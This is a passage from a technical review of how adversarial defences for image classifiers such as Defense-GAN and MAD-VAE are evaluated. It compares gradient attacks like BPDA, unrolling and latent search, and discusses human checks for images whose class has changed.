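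The comparison is still not perfectly even. The BPDA attack penalised distance on every image, while the latent search could use the whole distance allowance to push an image further into the wrong class. Class changes probably also inflate the latent search's success rate more, because a generator can redraw a stroke. But they would have to account for at least 52 of its 97 percentage points to remove its lead over BPDA, so the ranking of the two attacks probably stands.

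Defense-GAN's robust accuracy of 3 percent was measured at a distance limit of 4.0. Its accuracy could be much higher at an ordinary limit such as 1.5, which allows far fewer images.

Lowering the limit, as Morlock and Wang suggest, also weakens the latent search for a reason unrelated to the defence. The misclassified images in the generator's range were on average 2.1 from the test images, so at a limit of 1.5 many test images may have none close enough. An evaluator who lowers the limit therefore also needs a pixel attack.

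### Pairs of images without a true label

Morlock and Wang's appendix describes the attack as a search for a pair of codes and attributes the 3 percent result to that search, although their example starts from a test image. The objection affects the two searches differently. The search around a test image starts from a digit with a known label, so a tighter limit or a human check can address the objection.

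The pair search has no such starting point, and neither of its images has to be close to a real one. On CelebA, the pairs tended to combine features of both classes and often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes. The two images in such a pair may correctly have different labels, or may have no correct label, so the 57 percent of close pairs with different labels is not an error rate.

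Training a separate generator for each class makes a change of class less likely. Buzhinsky and colleagues do this, so a search that starts from a 3 uses a generator trained only on 3s. This does not guarantee that the class stays the same. Chen and colleagues examined analysis by synthesis, which also has one VAE per class. With codes of 8 numbers, a VAE trained on one digit could not reconstruct the other digit well, but with 32 numbers it sometimes could.

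### When the label ought to change

A generous limit can also hide errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study altered images that people assign to a new class while the classifier keeps the old label. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier fails to respond to a real change. The ordinary kind is sensitivity-based, because the classifier responds to a change that does not matter. For an altered 3, the possibilities are as follows:

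| What people see | System answers 3 | System answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 | Correct | Sensitivity-based adversarial example |
| A 5 | Invariance-based adversarial example, although the usual count treats the answer as correct | Correct, although the usual count treats the answer as an error |
| No clear digit | No right answer | No right answer |

Morlock and Wang's objection concerns the case where people see a 5 and the system answers 5. The usual count is also wrong when people see a 5 and the system answers 3, and this error makes the defence look better than it is.

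Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. If the distance limit is below ε\*(x), every allowed image either keeps its class or becomes unrecognisable. If the limit is above ε\*(x), a classifier that gives every allowed image the same label, as a perfect robustness score requires, must be wrong about at least one of them.

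To find such images on MNIST, they slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize training digits of other classes, then pick the one closest to the test digit. Their L0 version then copies only some of the differing pixels, using a GAN to identify which partial copies look like real digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. The attack keeps only pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, so this change has an L2 norm between about 2.2 and 4.5. Much of that interval lies below 4.0, which supports Morlock and Wang's claim that a digit can change class within the limit. It also means 2.5 may not be safe for every digit.

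Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70 percent of its raters agreed on a new label. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The automated L0 attack changed the class of 55 of 100 digits, and the L∞ attack changed 21 at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. When one team member edited digits by hand at the 0.4 limit, 88 percent changed class. Automated searches therefore underestimate how many digits can change class within a limit.

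These images show a problem even with proofs of robustness. One certified defence is proven to keep at least 87 percent accuracy on MNIST against any L∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits at that limit, but it agreed with the human raters on only 63 percent of them, and on 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as right for every allowed image.

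Analysis by synthesis has the same weakness. Its Binary-ABS variant kept 60 percent accuracy at a distance limit of 0.4 by the usual measure. On the altered digits that had changed class, its labels matched people's only 8 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for an undefended classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues also show why Morlock and Wang's other remedy, a different metric, cannot fully solve the problem. An ideal metric would place every image of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any image of another digit. Anyone with such a metric could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and using the label of the nearest one. Building the metric is therefore as hard as classifying the digits perfectly. A better metric than L2 could still reduce the number of changed images that an evaluator has to catch.

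The problem also affects photographs. In one of their examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, so class changes are a smaller concern in most tests of diffusion purifiers than in the MNIST tests of Defense-GAN.

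### Attacks that replace the distance limit with human labels

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) drops the distance limit. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and the classifier labels differently. Such an image need not resemble an existing one, so its true class cannot be taken from an existing image's label.

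Their generator takes a latent code and an intended class. The attack starts from a random code and minimises a loss with three parts. The first is lower when the classifier under attack gives a wrong answer, the second keeps the code near its starting point so that the results vary, and the third is lower when a second classifier recognises the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image the second classifier recognises may still not look realistic to people, so the method still needs human evaluation.

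Five paid online workers labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as its true label. Workers could also answer that the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6 percent of the majority votes matched the known labels, so worker errors can explain few of the disagreements on generated images.

For each of two certified defences, Song, Kushman and colleagues produced 1,000 images per digit, all misclassified by design. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6 percent of the images against one defence and 88.8 percent against the other, but for the digit 1 the rates were only 48.3 and 57.3 percent. An evaluator who trusted the generator and the second classifier would have miscounted about half of the supposed 1s. The certificates cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so the confirmed images do not refute them, as Song and colleagues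 note.

Other generative attacks preserve the class more reliably. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked images of scenes and objects, and 99.2 percent of the majority votes matched the true class. The rate was 99.7 percent for small changes and 98.7 percent for coarser changes of style, a few of which made the image unrecognisable.

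Keeping the class is a weaker requirement than looking unaltered. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice such attacks, gathered more than 30,000 ratings and found that people easily tell attacked images from authentic ones. When a claim is stated as a distance limit, an attack that visibly changes the image still counts if the image stays within the limit and keeps its class.

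### Checking the successes of a latent search

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a defence with a latent search:

1. Run the attack separately at several limits, such as L2 norms of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0 on MNIST, and attack the undefended classifier at the same limits. Discarding the distant images from a single run at 4.0 is not enough, because that run had no reason to look for closer ones. Add a pixel attack at each limit.
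2. Draw a random sample of the successes at each limit. Show raters the image that the attacker submits, not the defence's reconstruction. Chen and colleagues found many ambiguous reconstructions, but if the submitted image is still a clear 3, an ambiguous reconstruction is the defence's failure.
3. Mix in as many unaltered test images, along with the generator's closest copies of some clean digits. The copies show how often the generator spoils a digit without any attack.
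4. Shuffle the images and hide the original image, the original label and the system's answer. Let raters answer that they see no clear digit, and fix the number of raters and the required level of agreement in advance.
5. Count a success only if the raters still give the image its original class. Otherwise, treat the test image as unbroken unless another attack breaks it. Report the changed images separately, with the system's answers.

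Suppose a latent search fools a defence on 9,700 of 10,000 test images, and raters find that 40 of 400 sampled successes no longer belong to the original class. An estimated 10 percent of the successes are then invalid, give or take about 3 percentage points. That leaves about 8,730 valid successes and raises the defence's accuracy from 3 percent to about 12.7 percent (roughly 10 to 16 percent, given sampling error). An evaluator who instead removed the roughly 970 invalid images from the test set would report 300 correct answers out of 9,030, or 3.3 percent. That figure assumes the attack could have fooled the defence on the removed images almost as often as on the rest without changing their class, which nobody has tested.

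## Computing a gradient through the projection

A pixel attack on Defense-GAN needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. Standard software can differentiate the generator and the classifier. The projection is harder, because it defines the latent code as the solution of an optimisation problem:

z\*(x) = the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖².

Because z\* has no explicit formula to differentiate, an attacker can differentiate through the descent that finds it, replace the descent with a simpler function, use the equation that holds at the solution, or estimate the gradient from the defence's outputs. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in the errors they introduce.

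### Differentiating the whole descent

Unrolling treats the descent steps as the layers of one long network and passes the gradient back through all of them. The chain rule involves a large matrix of derivatives for every step, but backpropagation only multiplies each matrix by a vector and never has to write the matrix out. Samangouei and colleagues had argued that these matrices make the computation prohibitive as the number of steps grows. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) puts the computation for such a backward pass at three to four times that for the forward pass. Memory is also manageable, because an attacker can store about one state in every √T of the T steps and recompute the others, which doubles the computing time (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018, *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*).

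Unrolling's main weakness is that it produces poor gradients. Even with no limit on distance, the unrolled attack on Defense-GAN rarely succeeded. Athalye and colleagues report that the attack's misclassification rate was under 5 percent on the strongest classifier and 30 percent on the weakest. The highest rate for MNIST is 8.4 percent, so the 30 percent presumably comes from a harder image dataset. Randomness cannot explain the failure, because Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker the random starting codes. Poor settings may explain a little of it, since the same attack left undefended MNIST classifiers with 3 to 14 percent accuracy when it should have reduced their accuracy to zero.

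Samangouei and colleagues also credited the long loop with making the defence more robust. Under a white-box FGSM attack, one classifier was 94.7 percent accurate with 25 descent steps and 98.8 percent with 200. But a short descent reconstructs even clean images badly. Another of their classifiers scored 92.7 percent on clean digits with 25 steps and 98.6 percent with 200, so poor reconstructions could account for the whole difference under attack.

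A gradient computed through a long loop can still be accurate. Suppose the generator is linear with a single latent number z, and each descent step closes a tenth of the gap between z and its best value. After T steps, the derivative of z with respect to the input is 1 − 0.9^T times its correct value. That is 41 percent after 5 steps, 88 percent after 20 and almost 100 percent after 200. The input enters at every step, so the late steps supply the derivative even though the influence of the early ones fades. In Langevin purification, by contrast, the input enters only at the start.

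A real generator is curved, which causes two problems. First, where the reconstruction error curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, each step enlarges the derivative. If it grows by 5 percent per step, it will be about 130 times larger after 100 steps. Second, the derivative can get worse before it improves, even when the descent converges smoothly. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) showed this for quadratic problems. With the step size that finds the solution fastest, the paper's bound on the derivative's error can first grow by a factor of roughly the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A smaller step size avoids this growth but slows convergence.

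Mehmood and colleagues extend the analysis beyond quadratic problems. If every step shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of at least ρ (rho), the error in the derivative after k steps is at most

ρ^k · (initial error in the derivative) + k · ρ^(k−1) · Γ · (initial error in the code),

where Γ (gamma) measures how much the derivatives of the update vary from place to place. For a linear generator Γ is zero and the second term disappears. For a curved one with ρ = 0.99, the multiplier k · ρ^(k−1) is 37 after 100 steps and still 27 after 200, although the code's own error has by then fallen to at most 13 percent of its initial value. This is only an upper bound, but it means that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a good gradient. Mehmood and colleagues recommend differentiating only the late steps, which multiplies the second term by a further ρ for every step left out.

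### Replacing the projection on the backward pass

On the backward pass, BPDA usually replaces the projection with the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The attack therefore computes the classifier's gradient at G(z\*) and applies it directly to the pixels of x.

The forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective. They warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

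The substitute can be a trained network instead of the identity. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Balaji and colleagues, 2019) replaces the descent loop with a trained network that maps an image to its code, so an attacker can differentiate that defence directly. An attacker could train a similar network for Defense-GAN and use it only on the backward pass. However, Chen and colleagues warn that such a network usually produces a less accurate code than the descent does, and that the resulting gradient could make the attack fail.

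### What BPDA loses with a linear generator

A linear generator shows how much error using the identity can introduce. Let G(z) = Az, where A is a matrix with 784 rows and 32 columns. The range is then a flat 32-dimensional space, and the nearest point to x in it is Px, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. P is an orthogonal projection, and Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) set out the properties of such projections in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*. P leaves points in the range unchanged and splits x into two perpendicular parts, Px inside the range and x − Px outside it.

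Let g be the gradient of the attack's loss at the reconstruction Px. A small change δ in the input changes the reconstruction by Pδ, so the loss rises by g · Pδ, which equals Pg · δ. The correct gradient is therefore Pg, whereas BPDA uses g. For a step of length s:

- the best direction, Pg, raises the loss by s · |Pg|;
- BPDA's direction, g, raises it by s · (g · Pg)/|g|, which equals s · |Pg|²/|g|.

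BPDA thus achieves a fraction |Pg|/|g| of the best possible increase. Suppose there are two pixels, the range is the horizontal axis and g = (3, 4). Then Pg = (3, 0), and a step of length 1 along it raises the loss by 3. BPDA takes a step of length 1 along g instead, which is (0.6, 0.8). The projection discards the 0.8, so the loss rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, or 60 percent of the best increase.

If g points in a random direction, |Pg|²/|g|² is on average the number of latent dimensions divided by the number of pixels. With 32 latent dimensions and 784 pixels, that is 0.041, and its square root is about 0.2. Each BPDA step would then achieve about a fifth of the best possible increase, so BPDA would need about five times the distance for the same effect. The share of the best increase is about 0.1 with 8 latent dimensions and 0.4 with 128. More iterations do not help if g stays constant, because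 every step wastes the same share of its length.

Chen and colleagues attribute BPDA's weakness to an assumption that the attacked image x lies near the range, so that x ≈ G(z\*). The linear case suggests a different cause. Even if x lies exactly in the range, where the identity and the projection have the same output, BPDA uses g instead of Pg because the two functions have different derivatives. The error depends on how much of the classifier's gradient lies along the range, and a range with fewer dimensions usually contains less of it.

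### Using the condition for a minimum

Implicit differentiation ignores the path of the descent and uses only its end point. At a minimum, the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to z is zero. If x changes slightly, z\* has to move so that the slope stays zero, and this determines its derivative. Let J be the matrix of the generator's derivatives at z\*. The pixel gradient is then

J · (JᵀJ − C)⁻¹ · Jᵀ · g,

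where C adds up the curvature of the generator at each pixel, multiplied by that pixel's reconstruction error x − G(z\*). The matrix in brackets is half the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to z. For a linear generator C is zero and the formula gives exactly Pg. C is also zero when x lies in the range of a curved generator.

Chen and colleagues reject this method because it requires inverting the Hessian at every attack step, which takes a lot of computation if the code is long. With 32 latent numbers, however, the inversion takes only about 33,000 multiplications, and building the Hessian takes a few dozen extra differentiations of the generator. This is a small amount of computation compared with the hundreds of descent steps that find z\*. The objection matters more for generators whose codes have thousands of numbers, but even then the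 attacker can use conjugate gradients, an iterative method that solves the equation without building the Hessian.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the descent has reached a minimum. Shaban and colleagues point out that when the solution is only approximate, the error is uncontrolled and the computed gradient may not even point in a useful direction. Defense-GAN stops after 200 steps, so implicit differentiation gives the gradient of an idealised defence, which may differ from that of the real one.

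### Estimating the gradient from outputs

A black-box estimate needs no derivatives. Natural evolution strategies (NES) add random noise to the image n times, run the complete defence on each copy, and average the noise vectors weighted by the resulting losses:

gradient ≈ (1/(nσ²)) · Σ noiseᵢ · L(x + noiseᵢ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy when the image has many pixels. In the linear example, a step along an estimate from 50 copies achieves about 24 percent of the best increase, even if the defence itself is deterministic. Reaching 90 percent would take about 3,300 copies. For a random g, 50 copies therefore do only slightly better per step than BPDA, at 50 times the cost. But the errors of NES are random and partly cancel over many steps, whereas BPDA can repeat the same error.

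### Stepping back from the solution

The attack Chen and colleagues propose, which they call the inversion attack, differentiates only a short stretch of descent near the solution. It minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ · max(0, score of the true class − score of the wrong class),

where x′ is the attacked image and λ sets the weight of misclassification against distance. Each of its 75 updates works as follows:

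1. Run an encoder on x′ to get a starting code, and descend from there to z\*. The encoder only shortens the descent, so its errors do little harm.
2. From z\*, take five steps uphill on the reconstruction error.
3. Take five steps back down to z\*, and record them.
4. Differentiate through those five recorded steps, and use the result to update x′.

Chen and colleagues choose the step size for the backtracking with a short pilot run. They prefer a large one, provided the descent can still return to z\*, because they want the five steps to cover as much of the error surface as possible.

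They prove that, under certain conditions, this gradient approximates the first few terms of an infinite series whose sum is the true derivative. The theorem does not establish whether five terms are enough. Shaban and colleagues, whose proof partly inspired theirs, show that when the reconstruction error is bowl-shaped near the solution, each extra step multiplies the error in the gradient by 1 − γα, where γ is the step size and α the smallest curvature.

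The error therefore depends on the shallowest direction. For example, if a linear generator has two latent directions, and each descent step closes half the remaining gap in the first but only 1 percent in the second, differentiating five steps recovers 97 percent of the derivative in the first direction and 5 percent in the second. If the correct gradient weights both equally, a step along the estimate achieves 74 percent of the best increase. Differentiating 50 steps would raise this to 92 percent. Unlike BPDA's gradient, the estimate always stays within the range of a linear generator, but it can underweight useful directions there.

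The uphill steps may matter less than differentiating only a few steps. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that z\* is exactly optimal, so the slope there is zero. Uphill steps would not move the code, and the attack would just differentiate five ordinary steps taken at the solution. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) uses a similar method without the uphill steps. Deep equilibrium models are networks whose output is the fixed point of a repeated calculation, and the attack differentiates a few steps of that calculation from an intermediate state.

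The table compares the methods for a Defense-GAN with 32 latent numbers. The step counts for BPDA, NES and the inversion attack come from Chen and colleagues, and the same 300 descent steps are assumed for the other two methods.

| Method | Cost of one attack step | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 300 descent steps and a backward pass through all of them | Curvature along the path |
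| BPDA with the identity | 300 descent steps | Parts of the gradient that the projection discards |
| Implicit differentiation | 300 descent steps and a system of 32 equations | A descent that stops before the minimum |
| NES with 50 copies | 15,000 descent steps | Random noise |
| Inversion attack | 150 descent steps, plus five up and five down | Directions in which the descent converges slowly |

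The inversion attack needs half as much computation as BPDA only because it uses the encoder, which BPDA could use too. The counts also leave out the encoder's training and the pilot run.

No single method suits every defence. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that adapt to each input at test time. They warn that BPDA with the identity can be weak when the defence runs many iterations. Their strongest attacks used BPDA on five defences, ordinary gradients on two, images transferred from the underlying classifier on one, and a search that used only the predicted labels on one. All nine defences were less robust than published, and one had an accuracy of 3.7 percent under attack instead of 51 percent.

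### The inversion attack's results on Defense-GAN

Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on two binary classification tasks, telling 3s from 5s in MNIST and planes from horses in CIFAR-10, and plotted accuracy against distance for 100 images. On both tasks, the inversion attack reduced accuracy more than BPDA and NES did at the same distance. For MNIST, they also varied the length of the latent code and measured the mean L2 distance each attack needed, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

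| Latent numbers | Inversion attack | BPDA | BPDA's distance relative to the inversion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 1.28 times |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 1.64 times |
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 2.01 times |

Shortening the code makes BPDA less effective, as the linear example predicts, but barely affects the inversion attack. An evaluator who used only BPDA would have concluded that cutting the code from 32 numbers to 8 made Defense-GAN much more robust.

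BPDA's disadvantage is smaller than the linear example predicts for a random gradient. For Chen and colleagues' 1,024-pixel images, the example predicts that BPDA needs 5.7 times the distance with 32 latent numbers and 11.3 times with 8. A real classifier's gradient probably lies more along the range than a random one does, because the classifier was trained on images that resemble those in the range.

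The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the gradient. One of the inversion attack's two starting images comes from a latent search, and Chen and colleagues describe no second start for BPDA. Part of the inversion attack's advantage may come from that search. Running BPDA from the same two images would show how much the search contributes.

### Analysis by synthesis

Chen and colleagues also attacked analysis by synthesis, a defence that picks the class whose VAE best accounts for the image. In this case, the baseline they list as BPDA is an attack that the defence's designers built for it.

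| Latent numbers | Inversion attack | BPDA baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.90 | 5.34 |
| 16 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 8 | 4.85 | 6.16 |

The better gradient through the projection is unlikely to explain this gap. In Defense-GAN, the code minimises the reconstruction error but the attacker wants to change the classifier's output, so the movement of z\* affects the gradient. In analysis by synthesis, each class's score is the same quantity that its code minimises. A small movement of the code away from the minimum leaves that quantity unchanged to first order, so the attacker can hold the codes fixed and still get the correct gradient. To get a 3 classified as a 5, the attacker follows this gradient, which points along the difference between the best reconstruction as a 5 and the best reconstruction as a 3. The movement of the codes contributes to the gradient only if the search for them has not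 converged. The two starting images or the adjustment of λ may explain more of the gap.

Analysis by synthesis became easier to fool as its codes got longer, and the distance fell from 4.85 to 3.90. Chen and colleagues link this to the holes in the latent space. They say longer codes let the VAE for one digit produce images of the other, which makes comparing reconstructions less informative.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop both defences from using codes in the holes. For Defense-GAN, they penalised codes whose coordinates did not look like a sample from the normal distribution used in training. This penalty ignores the order of the coordinates, so shuffling a good code leaves the penalty unchanged but can produce an entirely different image. For analysis by synthesis, they penalised codes with a low probability density compared with those of the training images. With these penalties,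 Defense-GAN could still produce images unlike the training data, and analysis by synthesis did not become significantly more robust. They suggest less flexible generators, with shorter or sparser codes, but did not test them. They report that, even with the holes, both defences protected about as well as adversarial training.

### When a latent search matches a pixel attack

The linear generator also allows a comparison with latent search, which needs no gradient through the projection. Suppose the test image x lies at a distance r from the range, and the L2 limit is ε. A pixel attack with the correct gradient changes x only in directions along the range, so it can move the reconstruction by the full ε. A latent search has to submit an image in the range. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from x to such an image is r² plus the squared distance it has moved from Px. The search can therefore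 move the reconstruction by at most

√(ε² − r²).

With ε = 1.5 and r = 1.2, this is √(2.25 − 1.44) = 0.9, or 60 percent of what the pixel attack can do. If r is greater than ε, no image in the range is within the limit.

| Distance r from the range | Possible movement at ε = 1.5 | Possible movement at ε = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 | 3.99 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 3.82 |
| 2.0 | No valid image | 3.46 |

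A latent search thus matches an exact pixel attack when the test image lies in the range, and nearly matches it when r is small compared with ε. It keeps at least 95 percent of the movement when r is below about 0.31ε. As r approaches ε, a failed latent search is little evidence of robustness.

Latent search can still beat a pixel attack that uses a poor gradient. BPDA's effective movement is ε · |Pg|/|g|, so latent search does better when √(ε² − r²) is larger. If the fraction |Pg|/|g| is 0.2, this holds for any r below 0.98ε. If it is 0.78, the value implied by Chen and colleagues' distances at 32 latent numbers, r has to be below about 0.63ε. The limit of 4.0 in the Defense-GAN tests favours latent search. This fits the published results, in which accuracy was much lower under Ilyas and colleagues' latent search than under Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack.

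In the linear case, an attacker can avoid both kinds of loss. If G(z′) is the reconstruction the attacker wants the defence to produce, the attacker can submit

x + G(z′) − G(z\*)

instead of G(z′). This image keeps the part of x that lies outside the range, so its distance from x is only the distance between the two reconstructions, and the projection still maps it to G(z′). The same formula shortens a BPDA attack by removing the part of the perturbation that the projection discards. With a real generator the result is only approximate, so the attacker has to run the defence on the new image and check that it is still misclassified.

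### What the linear case omits

A real generator's range is curved, so how far the reconstruction moves depends on where the image is. Suppose the range is a circle of radius 2. If the image lies 4 from the centre, a small sideways step of 0.1 moves the nearest point on the circle by only 0.05. If the image lies 1 from the centre, the same step moves it by 0.2. At the centre, all points of the circle are equally close, so a tiny change in the image can move the reconstruction to any of them. A pixel attack can exploit such places, most of which lie outside the range, where a latent search cannot go. It can therefore be stronger than one would expect from √(ε² − r²), even when r is small.

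The linear projection also has a single solution, which gradient descent eventually finds from any starting code. Defense-GAN stops early and keeps the best of ten runs, so a small change in the image can change which run is best and make the reconstruction jump. None of the derivatives above accounts for this jump.

The formulas assume an L2 limit and a classifier whose gradient is constant over the perturbation. Under an L∞ limit, Pythagoras' theorem no longer combines the distance to the generator's range with the movement along it, so an evaluator has to measure the L∞ distance from each test image to the range. If the gradient changes, BPDA may waste less of its movement than the constant-gradient calculation implies, because errors in different directions can partly cancel.

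## When the attack shares the structure of the defence

An attack can reuse parts of the defence it tests. A latent search uses the defence's generator, and other attacks work on the defence's internal encoding of the image or repeat the procedure that made its training data. This often makes an attack much stronger, but if every attack in an evaluation reuses the same part, they can all miss the same errors. Using only attacks computed without the defence is also a mistake. Both mistakes appear in published evaluations, where a different kind of attack then lowered the accuracy by tens of percentage points.

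### Which images a latent search can reach

Let B be the set of images within the distance limit of a test image x, and let R be the range of the generator. A latent search can test only images that are in both B and R. If one of these images keeps its true class and fools the complete defence, the defence is not robust at x. If the search fails, it rules out adversarial examples in the overlap of B and R only if it was exhaustive, and it leaves the rest of B untested.

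Suppose images have two pixels, h and v, and the generator can produce only images with v = 0. A classifier assigns class A whenever h + 10v is positive. The test image (2, 0) belongs to class A. A latent search can change only h, so it has to move the image 2 units to change the label. A pixel attack can change the label by lowering v about 0.2 units. With a distance limit of 1, only the pixel attack succeeds.

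An exact projection in front of this classifier would reset v to zero, so the pixel attack would also need 2 units. An exhaustive latent search would be conclusive here because the projection is exact, the range is flat and the test image lies in it. In the previous section's linear example, the pixel attack had an advantage just because the test image lay outside the range. A curved range, or a descent that stops early, can increase that advantage.

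### Testing with the attack used in training

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced every colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The encoding jumps at each threshold, so ordinary gradient descent does not work on it. Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own attack on the encoded values, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They trained a classifier on images produced by seven steps of this attack and also used the attack to measure robustness.

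Athalye and colleagues attacked the same design with BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced the k-th of l positions in the encoding with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which has a nonzero slope once x passes the threshold k/l. (They describe the encoding as this ramp rounded down, but that would be zero almost everywhere, and rounding up gives the right values.) They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031.

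| Classifier with thermometer encoding | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding left about 50 percent accuracy at this limit, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

The weakness of LS-PGA is enough to explain why it missed so many errors, since the gap between the two attacks is 50 points even for the classifier that never trained on LS-PGA images. Athalye and colleagues call LS-PGA comparatively weak and say that a model trained against it could not adapt to a stronger attack. A restricted search space does not explain the missed errors, because every image within the limit has an encoding and an attack on the encodings can in principle reach them all.

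The original evaluation already included a sign that LS-PGA was a weak attack. Adversarial images made for another classifier, without using the encoding, cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67 percent. An attack with full knowledge of the defence should do at least as well, but LS-PGA only cut accuracy to 80 percent.

Athalye and colleagues compare running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. By the same comparison, an attack used in training resembles training data, and a good score against it is little evidence of how the defence will perform against other attacks. Li and Ji tested this with Defense-VAE, which learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones. They trained it on two of three attacks and tested it on the third, using clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. Leaving out either of the two single-step attacks lowered accuracy by less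 than two percentage points. Leaving out the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered it from 87 to 43 percent with one classifier and from 86 to 31 percent with another.

When Li and Ji added a fourth attack, DeepFool, to the training set, accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack returned to about 85 percent with both classifiers. They chose DeepFool because its perturbations resemble those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The recovery therefore shows that Defense-VAE can handle attacks similar to those it was trained on. An evaluator who counted the Carlini-Wagner attack as unseen would overestimate how well the defence handles new attacks.

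### Training only on latent changes

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested a classifier trained only on attacks that stay in a generator's range. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN for detailed images, on photographs from ten broad classes. They then replaced each photograph with a close match from the generator's range, which gave 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images. Because these images lie exactly in the range, poor reconstruction of the test images cannot affect the comparison.

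The latent attack changes each number in an image's code by at most 0.02, and the pixel attack changes each colour value by at most 4/255. The classifiers trained on five-step attacks and were tested on 50-step attacks.

| Training | Unattacked images | Latent attack | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Latent attacks only | 78.1% | 27.5% | 0.25% |
| Pixel attacks only | 73.3% | 7.2% | 38.9% |
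| Both | 78.0% | 20.5% | 37.9% |

The classifier trained on latent attacks labelled 1,982 of the 7,200 test images correctly under the latent attack, but only 18 under the pixel attack. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the training included no images outside the range. The two-pixel example shows how that can happen, since such training does not penalise a classifier for depending heavily on v. The classifier also failed under the pixel attack on the original photographs, most of which probably lie outside the range. Its accuracy on them was 73.9 percent without an attack and 0.35 percent under the pixel attack.

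Testing only with a weak pixel attack would have hidden most of the problem, because the classifier trained on latent attacks still had 21.7 percent accuracy under the single-step FGSM.

The 7.2 percent figure for pixel training cannot on its own refute a claim about the pixel limit, because the latent attack limits only the change to the code. Lin and colleagues give no combined score for the classifier trained on both attacks. Their 36.7 percent figure takes the worst case for each image across the pixel attacks only. The classifier's accuracy against an attacker who may use either kind of attack is at most 20.5 percent, and it is lower if the two attacks break different images.

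These figures come from the September 2020 preprint. The conference version by Lin and colleagues uses a larger StyleGAN latent space and reaches the same conclusion about latent training. In both versions, the classifier receives the image without purification. A projection would remove some of the changes that the pixel attack exploits, so the result for a purifier can't be predicted from the drop to 0.25 percent. But the drop shows that resistance to latent attacks does not guarantee resistance to pixel attacks.

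### Attacks computed without the purifier

Morlock and Wang's defence, MAD-VAE, adds training losses to Defense-VAE. A classification loss rewards reconstructions that a fixed classifier labels correctly. A proximity and distance loss gathers the latent codes of each digit around a centre and pushes the centres apart. Morlock and Wang tested MAD-VAE on MNIST with AdverTorch, a standard toolbox of attacks, and with the latent search of Ilyas and colleagues.

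The toolbox column below averages the five toolbox attacks that fooled the undefended classifier. It excludes a sixth, which changes a single pixel, because that attack left the classifier with 99.8 percent accuracy and so tested very little. For the latent search, a digit counts as correct only if the system labels it correctly at every noise setting.

| VAE | Toolbox attacks | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
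| Defense-VAE, rebuilt by Morlock and Wang | 97.1% | 33.5% |
| With proximity and distance loss | 98.4% | 32.9% |
| With both new losses | 99.0% | 28.4% |
| With classification loss | 99.0% | 27.3% |

The two versions that score highest on the toolbox images score lowest under the latent search. An evaluator who saw only the toolbox results would conclude that the classification loss removed nearly two thirds of the errors.

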